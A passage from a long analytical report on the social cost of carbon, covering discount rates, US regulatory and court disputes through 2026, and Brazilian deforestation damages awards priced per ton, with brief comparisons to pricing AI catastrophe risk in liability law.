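With a 4 percent return, Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent and an η of 1, the share saved is 97.5 percent, far more than any society saves. With an η of 2 it falls to about 49 percent, and adding technological progress to the model lowers it further, since later people would then be richer anyway. The objection therefore counts against combining a very low ρ with a low η, and someone can treat generations equally without accepting a share of 97.5 percent.

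At EPA's central parameters, ρ contributes only 0.2 points of the 2 percent near-term rate, so setting it to zero would lower the rate to 1.8 percent. The rest comes from assuming that future people will be richer and that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. An opponent of discounting could lower the rate more by disputing either assumption. How much less a dollar matters to the rich is, like the choice of ρ, partly an ethical question.

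EPA described its approach as based on observed behaviour, but acknowledged that the choice of discount rate is partly ethical. It couldn't have determined from the data alone whether the preferences of today's savers should decide how much to discount harm to people in 2200.

### Circular A-4 from 2003 to 2025

OMB proposed a revised Circular A-4 in April 2023 and issued it on November 9, in the same month as EPA's estimate. The new version set a default discount rate of 2 percent, and National Law Review reports that it dropped the 7 percent rate. For distant effects, the rate fell from 2.0 percent through 2079 to 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. OMB planned to update the rates every three years.

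The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 barely took effect. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* states that it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which revoked the revision and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB implemented the change in February. In April, OMB's director also rescinded the current version of a related circular on federal programmes and reinstated its 1992 text (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

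Restoring the 2003 circular made 3 and 7 percent the standard discount rates again, but that version also recommends considering rates below 3 percent when a rule has important effects on later generations. An agency could cite the circular to support a climate value at 2 percent, if the administration let it publish one. Interest-rate data hadn't changed since the previous switch between the two versions, so the return to 3 percent was a policy decision.

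### Estimates since 2022

Frances Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon due to structural model variation and uncertainties*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. After trimming the extremes, the average for a ton emitted in 2020 was $132. They also asked the researchers behind the studies which features a good model should have, then used a statistical model to predict what the estimates would have been with those features. The predictions averaged $283, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $32 to $874. The published average is a little under half of the $283, and the rest depends on the researchers' judgment.

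*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, a working paper by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, put the social cost of carbon much higher, at more than $1,000 a ton in the versions circulated in 2024. Most earlier studies compared countries that had unusually warm years with countries that didn't. That design leaves out anything that affects the whole world at once, including the effects of a warmer planet on storms and droughts everywhere. Bilal and Känzig instead measured how output responded to year-to-year changes in global temperature, and estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by 12 percent. Their method captures harm that the country comparisons miss, but it relies on a single global record covering several decades, which makes it harder to separate the effect of temperature from oil shocks and other global events.

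Climate tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, are mostly missing from EPA's estimate. Rennert and colleagues included a rough version of rapid ice loss in Antarctica and expected that adding other tipping points would raise their figure. Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, combined models of eight tipping points and found that together they raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent on average, with roughly a 10 percent chance of more than doubling it. Their result excludes any effects that the underlying studies did not model.

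The best-known recent damage study, *The economic commitment of climate change*, no longer stands. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published it in *Nature* in 2024. They used data on regions within countries to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth, according to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). The study projected that climate change would leave world output 19 percent lower in 2050 than it would be without further warming. Fergana News reports that the figure for 2100 was 62 percent, and that these losses were about three times earlier estimates.

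*Nature* published two critiques of the study in August 2025. One, by researchers at Stanford, showed that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan had greatly inflated the results. The other argued that the study had understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks and so don't count as separate pieces of evidence. The original team corrected the data, changed how their model handled underlying economic trends, and got a loss of 17 percent by 2050, according to the Daily Herald. The range around the estimate widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent.

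The authors retracted the paper in December 2025. The retraction notice, which Retraction Watch quotes, described the changes as "too substantial for a correction", and the authors said they would submit a new version for review. In a PIK statement (2025), they maintained that climate change does substantial economic harm that outweighs the cost of ambitious action. The revised estimate of 17 percent is close to the original 19, but the authors changed the method along with the data, so the similarity is weak evidence that the error didn't matter. EPA's $190 estimate came out before the study and did not rely on it.

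### Publishing one figure

These ranges describe two kinds of uncertainty. Rennert and colleagues' range of $44 to $413 covers the outcomes within one model, and $185 is their average. An institution that wants the expected harm can publish that average however wide the range is. The gap between $190 and more than $1,000 is a disagreement about the average itself, which averaging the runs of any one model can't settle. EPA's range of $120 to $340 doesn't cover this disagreement, since it shows only the effect of the discount rate.

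Averaging across studies can reduce the dependence on any one of them. EPA's three modules gave $190, $190 and $200 for a ton emitted in 2020, so withdrawing any one would have changed the result by about $5 at most. Adding a fourth study at $1,000 with equal weight would double the average to $395 but raise the median only from $190 to $195, though the comparison is rough because the studies discount differently. One unusual study can therefore dominate an average but has little effect on a median, even if it is right about a disaster that the others left out. The institution has to choose between the two methods before it knows which studies will be included, or critics will reasonably suspect that it chose the method to get the result it wanted.

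The discount rate is easier to settle than the damage, because a legislature or agency can fix it in advance, as it could a cap on catastrophic losses. Experts would then argue only about the damage. EPA makes it possible to separate the two questions by reporting every damage module at the same three rates.

An agency can also correct a figure when the research behind it proves wrong, but a court usually can't reopen a final damages award when a journal retracts a study the award relied on. A judge therefore has more reason than a regulator to be wary of a number that depends on one recent paper.

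## State lawsuits and the federal withdrawal of 2025

On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden re-established the interagency working group that the first Trump administration had disbanded. In February, the group published its 2016 values, adjusted for inflation. Any agency that put a dollar value on greenhouse gases had to use them until the group produced new ones. Twenty-three states challenged the values in two separate lawsuits, without waiting for an agency to use them in a rule that harmed the states. Both suits failed, but President Trump withdrew the values on his first day back in office in January 2025.

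### The injunction in Louisiana

Louisiana and nine other states sued in April 2021. On February 11, 2022, Judge James Cain of the federal district court for western Louisiana granted them a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before a full trial, because he thought they were likely to win on four grounds. He wrote that he was not deciding any question of climate science. The states' lawyers reproduce his ruling in *Appendix to Application to Vacate an Order* (Green, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022).

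Cain relied first on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. The states had put the cost of 83 regulatory actions that used social cost estimates at $447 billion to $561 billion. But that is the total cost of the actions, and a lower carbon value might have left many of them unchanged.

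He also held that the group should have invited public comment first, because a binding number is a kind of legislation. He agreed with the states that the values were arbitrary, listing ten of their arguments without analysing any of them. He also agreed that several statutes limit agencies to considering harm inside the United States, including the energy statute under which the Seventh Circuit had allowed the worldwide value in 2016.

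The states also drew on *California v. Bernhardt*, in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers had written that an agency cannot "flip-flop" with each new administration. They used her words to argue against bringing back the estimate she had defended.

The injunction barred agencies from using the group's work. It also barred any estimate that counted worldwide harm or did not use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The judges in the earlier cases had let the agency choose a new value, but Cain prescribed the method, taking it from a White House circular that had never bound agencies.

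The government asked for a stay, saying it would have to revise about 38 planned rules, 21 of them at the Energy Department. Cain found this hard to reconcile with its earlier argument that the values had too little effect to give anyone grounds to sue. The two claims are compatible, though, because an agency may have to redo its calculations even if none of the rules change as a result.

On March 16 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, suspended the injunction. The judges wrote that the estimates on their own "do nothing to the Plaintiff States", and they doubted that a court could make one administration follow its predecessor's internal guidance. In April the full court declined to reconsider, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Louisiana v. Biden*, and on May 26 the Supreme Court refused to lift the suspension. The Fifth Circuit dismissed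 the case in April 2023.

### Why the states had to wait

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, or face an imminent one, that the defendant's conduct caused and a court order would probably remedy. The states said the social cost of carbon values would lead to stricter rules, which would raise their energy bills and cut their tax revenue.

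Suppose an agency is considering two rules that would each prevent a million tons of carbon dioxide, worth $51 million at the official value of $51 a ton. The first costs $100 million and saves consumers $130 million on energy, so it is worthwhile at any carbon value. The second costs $160 million and also saves $130 million, so it is worthwhile only if the carbon value is at least $30 a ton. The official value can harm a state only if an agency writes a rule of the second kind, and nobody can tell in advance whether one will.

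The states in the Louisiana case could not point to such a rule. In *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reviewed their examples. The states complained about oil and gas leasing, but in a Utah sale the government had calculated the social cost of the emissions only for information. They also complained that EPA had rejected state air-quality plans, but the rejections the court cited dated from 2013 and 2016, before the interim values existed. At the hearing, their lawyer could not name a lease or project that the government had turned down because of the estimates.

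Missouri and twelve other states had already lost a parallel case. Judge Loken (2022), in *State of Missouri v. Joseph Biden, Jr*, wrote for the Eighth Circuit that the feared harm would occur only if an agency proposed a rule, analysed its costs and benefits, and chose to price the emissions. He contrasted this with *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge a wildlife agency's opinion before another agency had acted on it. That opinion practically determined how much water the ranchers would get from one irrigation project, whereas the carbon value was one factor among many in decisions that agencies had not yet made.

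Loken also disagreed with Cain about public comment, doubting that a group set up to advise the president was an "agency" that had to ask for comments. In October 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Missouri v. Biden*. Analysts quoted in Scientific American's *Key Biden Climate Pollution Metric Is Safe* expected the dispute to return to court once agencies relied on the values in rules and permits.

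Neither appeals court decided whether the values were sound. The states reasonably complained that they would have to challenge the same number in every rule, and the Fifth Circuit acknowledged that this was frustrating. Anyone who objects to the number's withdrawal faces the same obstacle, since they must wait for a decision that harms them before they can sue.

An AI developer that disliked an official estimate of the cost of an AI catastrophe would probably be in the same position as the states, unable to challenge the estimate in court until someone used it against the developer. In a damages case, the developer would have a specific sum at stake and could dispute the estimate before the judge and jury.

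### The order and the guidance

In September 2023, Biden extended the social cost of carbon beyond regulation by directing agencies to consider it in budgets, purchasing, environmental reviews and administrative penalties, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Setting penalties was the use most like the AI proposal, because an official would have used the carbon value in deciding what a violator had to pay.

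Trump's Executive Order 14154, issued on January 20, 2025, disbanded the group and withdrew its documents. The order described the calculation as illogical, politicized, poorly grounded in evidence and without a basis in legislation. It gave EPA 60 days to issue guidance and required the agency to consider eliminating the calculation from every federal permit and regulation. In March, EPA announced that it was also revisiting its own $190 estimate.

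Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued the guidance on May 5, about six weeks late. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then only to the minimum extent required. He expected the cases that call for a dollar value to be "few to none".

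Clark wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to count emissions or price them. If an appeals court held that a statute required it, he said, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the government's practice of obeying a ruling in the case at hand without following its reasoning in other cases. He said an agency that had to count emissions under such a ruling should still not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties were too great and a dollar figure would mislead the public.

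He listed eight uncertainties, several of them real, including economic growth, population and technology over the coming centuries. The first is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which scientists do not seriously dispute. The last is the choice of discount rate, an odd objection because the administration had just told agencies to return to the circular that prescribes 3 and 7 percent.

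### The Climate Working Group

In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by its Climate Working Group, a panel of five outside researchers. They argued that the social cost of carbon was too high and relied on uncertain assumptions. The report drew more than 59,000 comments, some from scientists and economists who checked its claims.

Two environmental groups sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government's outside advisory panels to have balanced membership and work in the open. The department disbanded the panel in September. On January 30, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts declared that the panel had been an advisory committee and that the government had broken the law. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the judge did not respond to the request to strike the report from the federal record.

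That ruling concerns how the department ran the panel and leaves open whether the panel was right about the carbon value. The act doesn't cover committees made up entirely of federal officials, which is one reason the interagency group never faced the same problem. An administration that uses outside experts to discredit an official number therefore has procedural duties that it would avoid by withdrawing the number.

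### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It also repealed the vehicle emission limits that depended on the finding. EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles gives it no power to set limits because of global climate change. Its economic analysis followed Clark's approach, counting the savings from repeal but putting no dollar value on the extra emissions.

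Opponents challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. Their case is mostly about what the statute means, which judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright*. If EPA's reading is right, no carbon value could have justified keeping the limits, and if it is wrong, the court can strike down the repeal without considering the economics. The court may therefore decide the case without ruling on whether EPA was allowed to leave out the social cost of carbon, though the repeal is the largest federal decision to do so.

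### Whether a missing number is a zero

Critics say the withdrawal effectively sets the social cost of carbon at zero, a value the Ninth Circuit rejected in the fuel economy case. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that the guidance meant "feelings, not facts" would guide policy.

The official value can determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. A hypothetical rule that costs $140 million, has $100 million of benefits unrelated to the climate, and prevents a million tons of carbon dioxide would have a net benefit only if the official value were above $40 a ton.

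| Period | Carbon value per ton | Net benefit of the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | about $7 | –$33 million |
| From February 2021 | $51 | $11 million |
| From November 2023 | $190 | $150 million |
| From May 2025 | none | –$40 million |

The last row is the same as it would be if the social cost of carbon were $0. Clark argues that comparing "highly uncertain" dollar figures with more concrete ones leads to bad decisions. But his guidance still lets agencies add up the concrete figures, so the total leaves out only the climate harm. The fuel economy agency had also left out only the climate harm, for much the same reason, and a court ruled against it.

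The defenders' argument from the statutes is stronger. Even the Ninth Circuit relied on a law that required the agency to consider the need to conserve energy. If Congress has limited an agency to considering other factors, a court can't fault it for leaving out carbon, however good the estimates are. But that depends on each statute, so the argument can't justify a general rule against pricing emissions.

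An agency that distrusts every estimate could instead publish the figure at which the rule breaks even, $40 a ton for the invented rule, and explain why it thinks the true harm is higher or lower. The 2003 circular that Trump restored recommends this kind of calculation, called threshold analysis, when an agency can't put a value on an important effect. Someone who believes the harm is between $50 and $1,000 a ton can then approve the rule without choosing a number within that range.

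### The case for leaving it dead

Some supporters of climate regulation also think the number should stay withdrawn. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, an essay from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy by an economist who worked on the Biden estimates, argues that losing the metric may help a future administration. The economist thinks Trump may be right about the metric but wrong to cite its flaws as a reason to repeal climate rules, because "unquantifiable does not mean small". Governments, for example, try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without estimating what a nuclear war would cost.

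On this view, the models extrapolate from past relationships to a world where people will adapt in ways nobody can predict. They give less weight to losses suffered by the poor because they measure harm by what people would pay to avoid it. Since reasonable assumptions can produce almost any value, a hostile official or judge can use the same models to justify doing nothing. The essay also argues that false precision damages trust in solid climate science.

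The essay's alternative is to choose an emissions target first. In 2009 Britain replaced its damage-based carbon values with ones consistent with its climate targets. But Parliament had made those targets binding in 2008, and the essay concedes that the United States has no such law. An American agency that dropped the social cost of carbon would still have to compare costs and benefits, with less basis for valuing climate damage.

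The essay's other comparison, with life insurance, undermines its argument. People buy cover without knowing exactly how their death would affect others, but they still have to choose an amount. Similarly, a jury that wants to use damages to charge a developer for the risk of a catastrophe has to name a sum, whereas a legislature can ban a dangerous activity, and a regulator can set a threshold, without pricing the risk.

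### What survives in the states

The withdrawal applied only to the federal executive branch. Washington State's 2019 clean electricity law requires utilities to use the interagency group's August 2016 figures at a 2.5 percent discount rate, starting at $62 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars. The legislature adopted those figures two years after Trump first withdrew the document that contained them. A 2023 Minnesota law directed the state's utility commission to use the values in EPA's draft of its new estimate, with a central discount rate of 2 percent. New York's climate law requires the state's environmental department to set its own value for state agencies.

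A federal settlement may also outlast the policy change. In March 2023 a Utah coal company agreed to calculate the social cost of the emissions from any future expansion of a disputed mine, and the Bureau of Land Management agreed to consider the result.

Trump complained that the federal number had no basis in legislation. This was largely accurate, and it is why he could remove the number in a day. The Congressional Research Service had pointed out in 2022 that Congress could settle the matter by endorsing or rejecting the estimates in a statute. Only the legislature can change Washington State's figures, which makes them safer but is also why they are still based on models that EPA had replaced by 2023.

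A court that used an official value to set a damages award would have to decide what to do if the government withdrew that value between the injury and the trial. An expert could still defend the estimate on its merits, because a president's decision to withdraw it wouldn't weaken the research behind it. But the expert could no longer call it the government's current view, and the defendant could tell the jury that the government had rejected it.

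## Brazilian courts: carbon prices in actual damages awards

The American cases concern what agencies may count when they write rules and approve projects. Federal judges in Brazil have gone further and ordered landholders to pay damages for the climate harm of illegal deforestation, at a set price for each ton of carbon dioxide. The calculation fits on one line:

climate damages = hectares cleared × tons of carbon per hectare × 3.67 × price per ton of carbon dioxide

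Satellite images usually show how many hectares someone cleared, and forest studies estimate how much carbon an average hectare holds. Multiplying tons of carbon by 3.67 gives tons of carbon dioxide. Because Brazil has no official social cost of carbon, much of the argument has been about the price per ton.

The plaintiffs are usually public bodies, mainly the federal environment agency (IBAMA) and public prosecutors, who in Brazil also bring civil suits on the public's behalf. The damages normally go to a public fund. At a hearing in July 2023, the law professor Danielle Moreira counted 32 suits seeking damages for climate harm. *Quantificação da dimensão climática do dano ambiental* (Moreira, 2023) divides them into nine over illegally stored timber, 22 over clearing in a single Amazon settlement, and one over charcoal.

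### The timber suits of 2018 and 2019

IBAMA began filing the nine timber suits in December 2018, against defendants it had caught storing logs without a licence or proof of legal origin. It had no cleared plot to measure, so it used the volume of the logs to estimate the area of forest they came from. The estimate was 30.46 hectares for the company Madeira Nova Aliança and 29.57 for Madeireira Madevi. IBAMA then estimated the emissions with a method from the Amazon Fund, which collects donations from governments and companies to reduce deforestation. It multiplied the result by a price that it called the social cost of carbon, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

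In January 2019 the federal court in Santarém, in the state of Pará, froze assets of both companies but refused to count the social cost of carbon toward the total. JUMA's *IBAMA vs. Madeira Nova Aliança*, a case history from Moreira's research group, says the court refused because the figure lacked technical support and the amount looked disproportionate at first sight. The concern about disproportion is understandable, since IBAMA valued the whole Nova Aliança suit at R$3.29 million (reais) and the court later put the ordinary material damage at R$327,201, so most of the claim was presumably for carbon. The court also had to decide on the freeze at the start of the case, before either side had presented expert evidence.

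Madevi argued that it should not have to pay for emissions because it didn't extract timber itself. This is a weak defence in Brazil, where environmental law also holds people liable for damage they cause indirectly. The stronger objection was that nobody had established what a ton of emissions should cost.

### A protocol with a $5 minimum

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which issues rules and guidelines for Brazil's courts, took up that question. In a 2021 resolution, it had already told judges to consider the effect on the global climate when awarding environmental damages, but the method remained unsettled. The CNJ consulted the public in late 2022 and held the July 2023 hearing. A working group of judges, academics and outside researchers then drafted guidance in two parts. The first covers satellite evidence. The second, CNJ's *Protocolo para julgamento de ações ambientais*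 (2024), covers climate damage from deforestation and forest fires.

The protocol's method starts with an online calculator built by the Amazon Environmental Research Institute (IPAM). The user enters the size of the cleared area, and the calculator estimates the carbon lost, using figures for the relevant type of vegetation. The judge then needs a price to convert that carbon into damages.

Several participants in the CNJ's public hearing wanted a high carbon price. *Contribuição à Audiência Pública do CNJ sobre parâmetros de quantificação de danos* (Peres, 2023) supported a proposal from the environmental prosecutors' association to use the OECD's figure of €60 a ton. In an article later that year, Ramiro Peres and Gabriel Wedy criticised the main alternative, the $5 a ton that the Amazon Fund had used in its first fundraising round in 2008 and 2009. That price applied to emissions avoided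 in 2006 and did not come from any broad study. They also warned that such prices follow the supply of carbon credits, which were then selling for around $2.

Their article also shows that the €60 reflects the cost of cutting emissions rather than the harm they do. The OECD took it from work on the price that would make countries meet their emissions targets, and Britain has set its carbon values in a similar way since 2009. The $5 was a price for donations. Neither figure comes from a model of climate damage, as the American estimates do, although Brazilian lawyers call both the social cost of carbon.

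The working group wanted to use a true social cost of carbon, according to Dialogue Earth's *Brazilian courts have begun accounting for climate damage*. But no Brazilian authority had set one, and the group's deputy coordinator, federal judge Rafaela Santos Martins da Rosa, said agreeing on a price was difficult. The group settled on the Amazon Fund's price of $5 as a minimum and advised judges to use a higher price if the government recognises one.

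$5 is hard to defend as an estimate of harm. It is less than a quarter of the American government's central value in 2010 and about a fortieth of EPA's $190. Its advantages are that a Brazilian public institution had already used it and that few defendants could plausibly call it too high. The protocol is also not binding, since the CNJ recommendation that introduced it provides only that courts "may" adopt it.

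### The Antimary awards

The 22 suits in Moreira's count concern Antimary, a settlement on federal land in the state of Amazonas where traditional communities gather Brazil nuts and other forest products. Federal prosecutors sued people who had registered plots there that satellite images showed stripped of forest. The judgment against one of them, Joel de Souza, sets out the whole calculation. The Justiça Federal da 1ª Região (2024), the federal court system that covers the Amazon, issued it in September 2024:

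- 172.43 hectares × 189.54 tons of carbon = 32,682 tons of carbon
- 32,682 × 3.67 = 119,944 tons of carbon dioxide
- 119,944 × $5 × R$5.50 per dollar = R$3,298,469

Souza said he had only rented pasture there for his cattle, after someone else had cleared it, and had put the land in his name to get a bank loan. The judge held that the registration was enough to make him liable, and added that he had benefited from the clearing in any case. Souza also had to restore the forest and pay R$603,505 for moral harm to the community, less than a fifth of the climate damages.

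The judge quoted Wedy and Peres's criticism of the $5 price at length but still used that price. He noted that the price was far below the OECD's figure, that Souza hadn't disputed it, and that a Brazilian court can't award more than the plaintiff requests. The same emissions would have cost Souza about R$39 million at €60 a ton and the exchange rate IBAMA used in a 2023 suit.

A second Antimary award has received more attention. Dialogue Earth reports that in April 2025 a court ordered Paolo de Lima Paulo to pay R$1,957,677.57, or about $352,000, for almost 79,000 tons at $5 each. But 79,000 tons at $5 comes to $395,000, a difference probably explained by the exchange rate. In a similar case against Carlos Eduardo de Oliveira Lima, the federal court in Amazonas (Seção Judiciária do Amazonas) converted dollars at R$4.96. At that rate, Paulo's award works out to 78,939 tons, which matches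 the reported tonnage. The $352,000 figure implies a rate of about R$5.56, presumably the rate when the journalists converted the award.

| Defendant | Hectares | Tons of carbon per hectare | Tons of carbon dioxide | Reais per dollar | Climate damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souza | 172.43 | 189.54 | 119,944 | 5.50 | R$3,298,469 |
| Lima | 144.65 | 159.69 | 84,682 | 4.96 | R$2,100,102 |
| Paulo | – | – | 78,939 (implied) | 4.96 (assumed) | R$1,957,678 |

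Dialogue Earth credits the protocol for the price in Paulo's case. The protocol may have helped, but prosecutors had asked for $5 in the suits against Souza and Lima before it existed, and neither judge cited it when setting the price. A standard formula makes it easy to decide many cases quickly, but also to copy mistakes from one to the next. The Lima judgment, issued after July 2025, repeats the earlier ruling's reasoning almost word for word. It still describes the creation of the CNJ's working group as good news, although the group had by then finished this part of its work. It also gives IPAM's carbon estimate as 144.65 tons per hectare, which is the number of hectares, before using 159.69 in the calculation.

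### Judges who refused to award climate damages

Da Rosa told Dialogue Earth in 2025 that there was no record of a Brazilian judge refusing to apply the protocol. The Madevi case contradicts this. In March 2025 the Santarém court held Madevi liable for the environmental damage but rejected the climate claim because no report or technical study supported the amount. According to JUMA's *IBAMA vs. Madeireira Madevi*, IBAMA then filed a motion arguing that the court had overlooked the protocol. The court dismissed the motion, and IBAMA appealed in April.

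Nine months after the Madevi judgment, the same court accepted almost the same argument against Nova Aliança. Its first judgment in the case, in October 2024, had awarded nothing for carbon. In December 2025 the Justiça Federal da 1ª Região (2025) corrected that judgment, holding that it should have considered the protocol and the 2021 resolution. The judge ordered the company to pay the social cost of carbon at no less than $5 a ton. She left the exact amount to the enforcement phase because setting it required technical evidence and argument from both sides. If the court uses 161 tons of carbon per hectare, a figure from other Amazon suits, the minimum will be about $90,000. JUMA lists the case as finally decided and in enforcement.

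In a case from Ulianópolis, also in Pará, the court refused less directly. IBAMA sued a landowner's estate and heirs over 913 hectares of cleared forest. An environmental group, Observatório do Clima, joined as a friend of the court and calculated the climate damage at R$23.2 million, using the $5 price. In August 2025 the court ordered the heirs to let the forest regenerate but awarded no damages. Climate Case Chart reports that the judge praised this kind of calculation but would not base an award directly on a generic price per ton, because no expert had testified and the parties had not fully argued the point. The judge also saw no direct causal link to the heirs, and the land was already recovering, so the climate claim might have failed even with better evidence.

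JUMA's *Brazilian Climate Litigation Platform*, last updated in June 2026, lists judgments in seven of the nine timber suits. In four, the judges awarded the social cost of carbon, and in three they refused. Those who refused cited the lack of expert evidence and of any consensus or legal standard for the amount. Some of the judges who awarded it left the calculation for later, with $5 as the minimum. Others fixed a sum immediately, based on the seriousness of the harm, the defendant's degree of fault and its economic size. Those awards look more like punishment than compensation, because a defendant's fault and wealth don't affect how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide does.

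Many deforestation suits also fail before a judge considers the carbon price. *Efetividade da litigância climática na Amazônia* (Silva and Frazão, 2025) cites a study of 506 earlier suits that relied heavily on satellite data. Only 51 ended in an effective judgment against the defendant, and courts dismissed 78 percent without deciding the merits. (The article puts the success rate at 8 percent, but 51 of 506 is 10 percent.) Satellite images can prove deforestation without proving who is responsible. Federal prosecutors nevertheless filed another 193 suits in late 2024, against more than 600 people, seeking R$1.3 billion for environmental damage.

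### The freeze on Dirceu Kruger's assets

The largest sum in these cases comes from a suit that no court has finally decided. In September 2023 the attorney general's office, acting for IBAMA, sued the cattle rancher Dirceu Kruger over 5,600 hectares of Amazon forest, which it said he had cleared and burned between 2003 and 2016. A preliminary order from the Justiça Federal da 1ª Região reproduces IBAMA's calculation:

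- 5,600 hectares × 161 tons of carbon = 901,600 tons
- 901,600 × €60 × R$5.40 per euro = R$292,118,400

IBAMA applied the OECD's price of €60 per ton of carbon dioxide to 901,600 tons of carbon without converting the units. Multiplying the tonnage by 3.67, as the court did in Souza's case, gives 3.3 million tons of carbon dioxide and a claim of about R$1.07 billion. NHTSA had mixed up the same two units in the fuel economy case. The table shows how much the result depends on the price and the conversion.

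| Price per ton | 901,600 tons, as claimed | 3.31 million tons, after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (protocol minimum) | $4.5 million | $16.5 million |
| €60 (OECD) | €54 million | €199 million |
| $190 (EPA, for a ton emitted in 2020) | $171 million | $629 million |

The last row somewhat overstates what EPA's method would give, because it assigns lower values to earlier emissions and Kruger's clearing took place before 2020. Even so, the choice between $5 and $190 changes the size of the claim far more than any dispute about the forest is likely to.

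In July 2024 the court froze Kruger's assets up to the full R$292 million. A freeze keeps a defendant from disposing of property that he may later need to pay damages, but it doesn't decide whether he owes any. The court also immediately barred Kruger from official credit and from buying or selling cattle, and gave him 90 days to submit a plan for capturing carbon. The Guardian wrongly reported that a court had ordered him to pay more than $50 million, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2024) repeated the error in its headline. JUMA's *IBAMA vs. Dirceu Kruger* still lists the case as pending and records no ruling after July 2024.

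The judge had earlier made IBAMA rewrite its claims because several were vague and might overlap. Kruger already faced at least six other civil suits over deforestation on public land. If one court makes him pay to replant a forest and another makes him pay to capture the carbon that forest used to hold, he may pay twice for part of the same harm.

### What a minimum price achieves

The Nova Aliança correction shows the value of a minimum price. The same court had refused to freeze assets for carbon in 2019 because the figure lacked support, and it awarded nothing in its 2024 judgment. Once the judge accepted the protocol's minimum, she could impose liability without deciding which estimate of climate damage was right. A minimum also limits how much judges' awards can differ at the low end, and lets landholders estimate what illegal clearing might cost.

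However, the minimum can easily become the normal price. Plaintiffs know that $5 is the safest request, and the judge can't award more than they ask for. In June 2026, state prosecutors in Rondônia sued over 1,272 hectares of cleared forest and again used $5. That made the climate damage about R$17.5 million, less than a fifth of their R$93 million claim. The protocol allows a higher price if the government adopts one, but until then prosecutors have little reason to risk a dispute by asking for more. If EPA's $190 is roughly right, an award at $5 covers less than 3 percent of the harm, although Brazilian law calls for full reparation.

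A minimum price also leaves defendants free to hire experts to dispute the number of tons. The Rondônia prosecutors assumed 550.5 tons of carbon dioxide per hectare, and the court in Souza's case used about 696. Observatório do Clima's figure of R$23.2 million for Ulianópolis implies roughly 1,000, at an exchange rate of R$5 to the dollar. These numbers differ partly because forests differ and because the Ulianópolis figure may count more than the carbon released.

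The price also helps little where there is no agreed method for counting emissions. Da Rosa said that judges could still reject claims outside deforestation and fire for lack of such a method, and that the CNJ had not set one for methane from illegal livestock farming. An environmental group is already suing over emissions from a coal power plant in the state of Paraná.

Indonesian courts have also put a price on climate damage. They have upheld claims for compensation after forest clearing for palm oil plantations, and for carbon dioxide released by fires and peatland destruction, according to Dialogue Earth. It describes Brazil as unique in having such a thorough national method. Da Rosa believes other countries could use the same steps if they adjusted the carbon estimates to their own vegetation.

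### Why deforestation is easier to price than an AI catastrophe

Brazilian courts measure carbon emissions in tons, so a judge who knows the number of tons needs only a price per ton. A legislature could set a minimum price for AI risk too, but a court would need to know what to multiply it by. It could count the AI systems a company released, but then a harmless system would carry the same price as a dangerous one. Measuring how much each system added to the chance of catastrophe would bring back the problem that the minimum price was meant to avoid.

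Strict liability also helps Brazilian plaintiffs, who have to connect the defendant to the damage but don't have to prove carelessness, so Souza had to pay for land that he said someone else had cleared. But Silva and Frazão describe a case in which the federal appeals court rejected a claim because the defendant merely owned land near the cleared area. Punitive damages for an AI near miss would also require proof of misconduct, and American law limits such awards in other ways.

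Who sues also matters. When IBAMA or a prosecutor sues, the award goes to a public fund, so nobody has to explain why one victim should collect money for harm to the whole world. A hospital that sued over its disabled computers and asked for the expected cost of a global disaster would have to explain why it should receive that money.

Brazilian judges treat the climate harm as already done. In Souza's case, the judge relied on a 2023 book by da Rosa, who also helped draft the protocol, that describes direct climate damage as present and complete, and as growing with each new emission. On this view, the injury is the loss of the stored carbon and of the trees that would have absorbed more. The prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that Souza's emissions caused a particular drought, or estimate the chance that they will contribute to a catastrophe. Most of the economic loss from those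 emissions is still in the future, but uncertainty about its size affects only the carbon price.

A court could try the same approach with AI by treating the public's exposure to a risk as an injury in itself, complete on the day a developer releases an unsafe system. The court would still have to measure that exposure, and while satellites can photograph a cleared forest, a near miss may leave no physical trace of the larger disaster that could have happened.

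## American damages law: which official values juries may hear and whose harm counts

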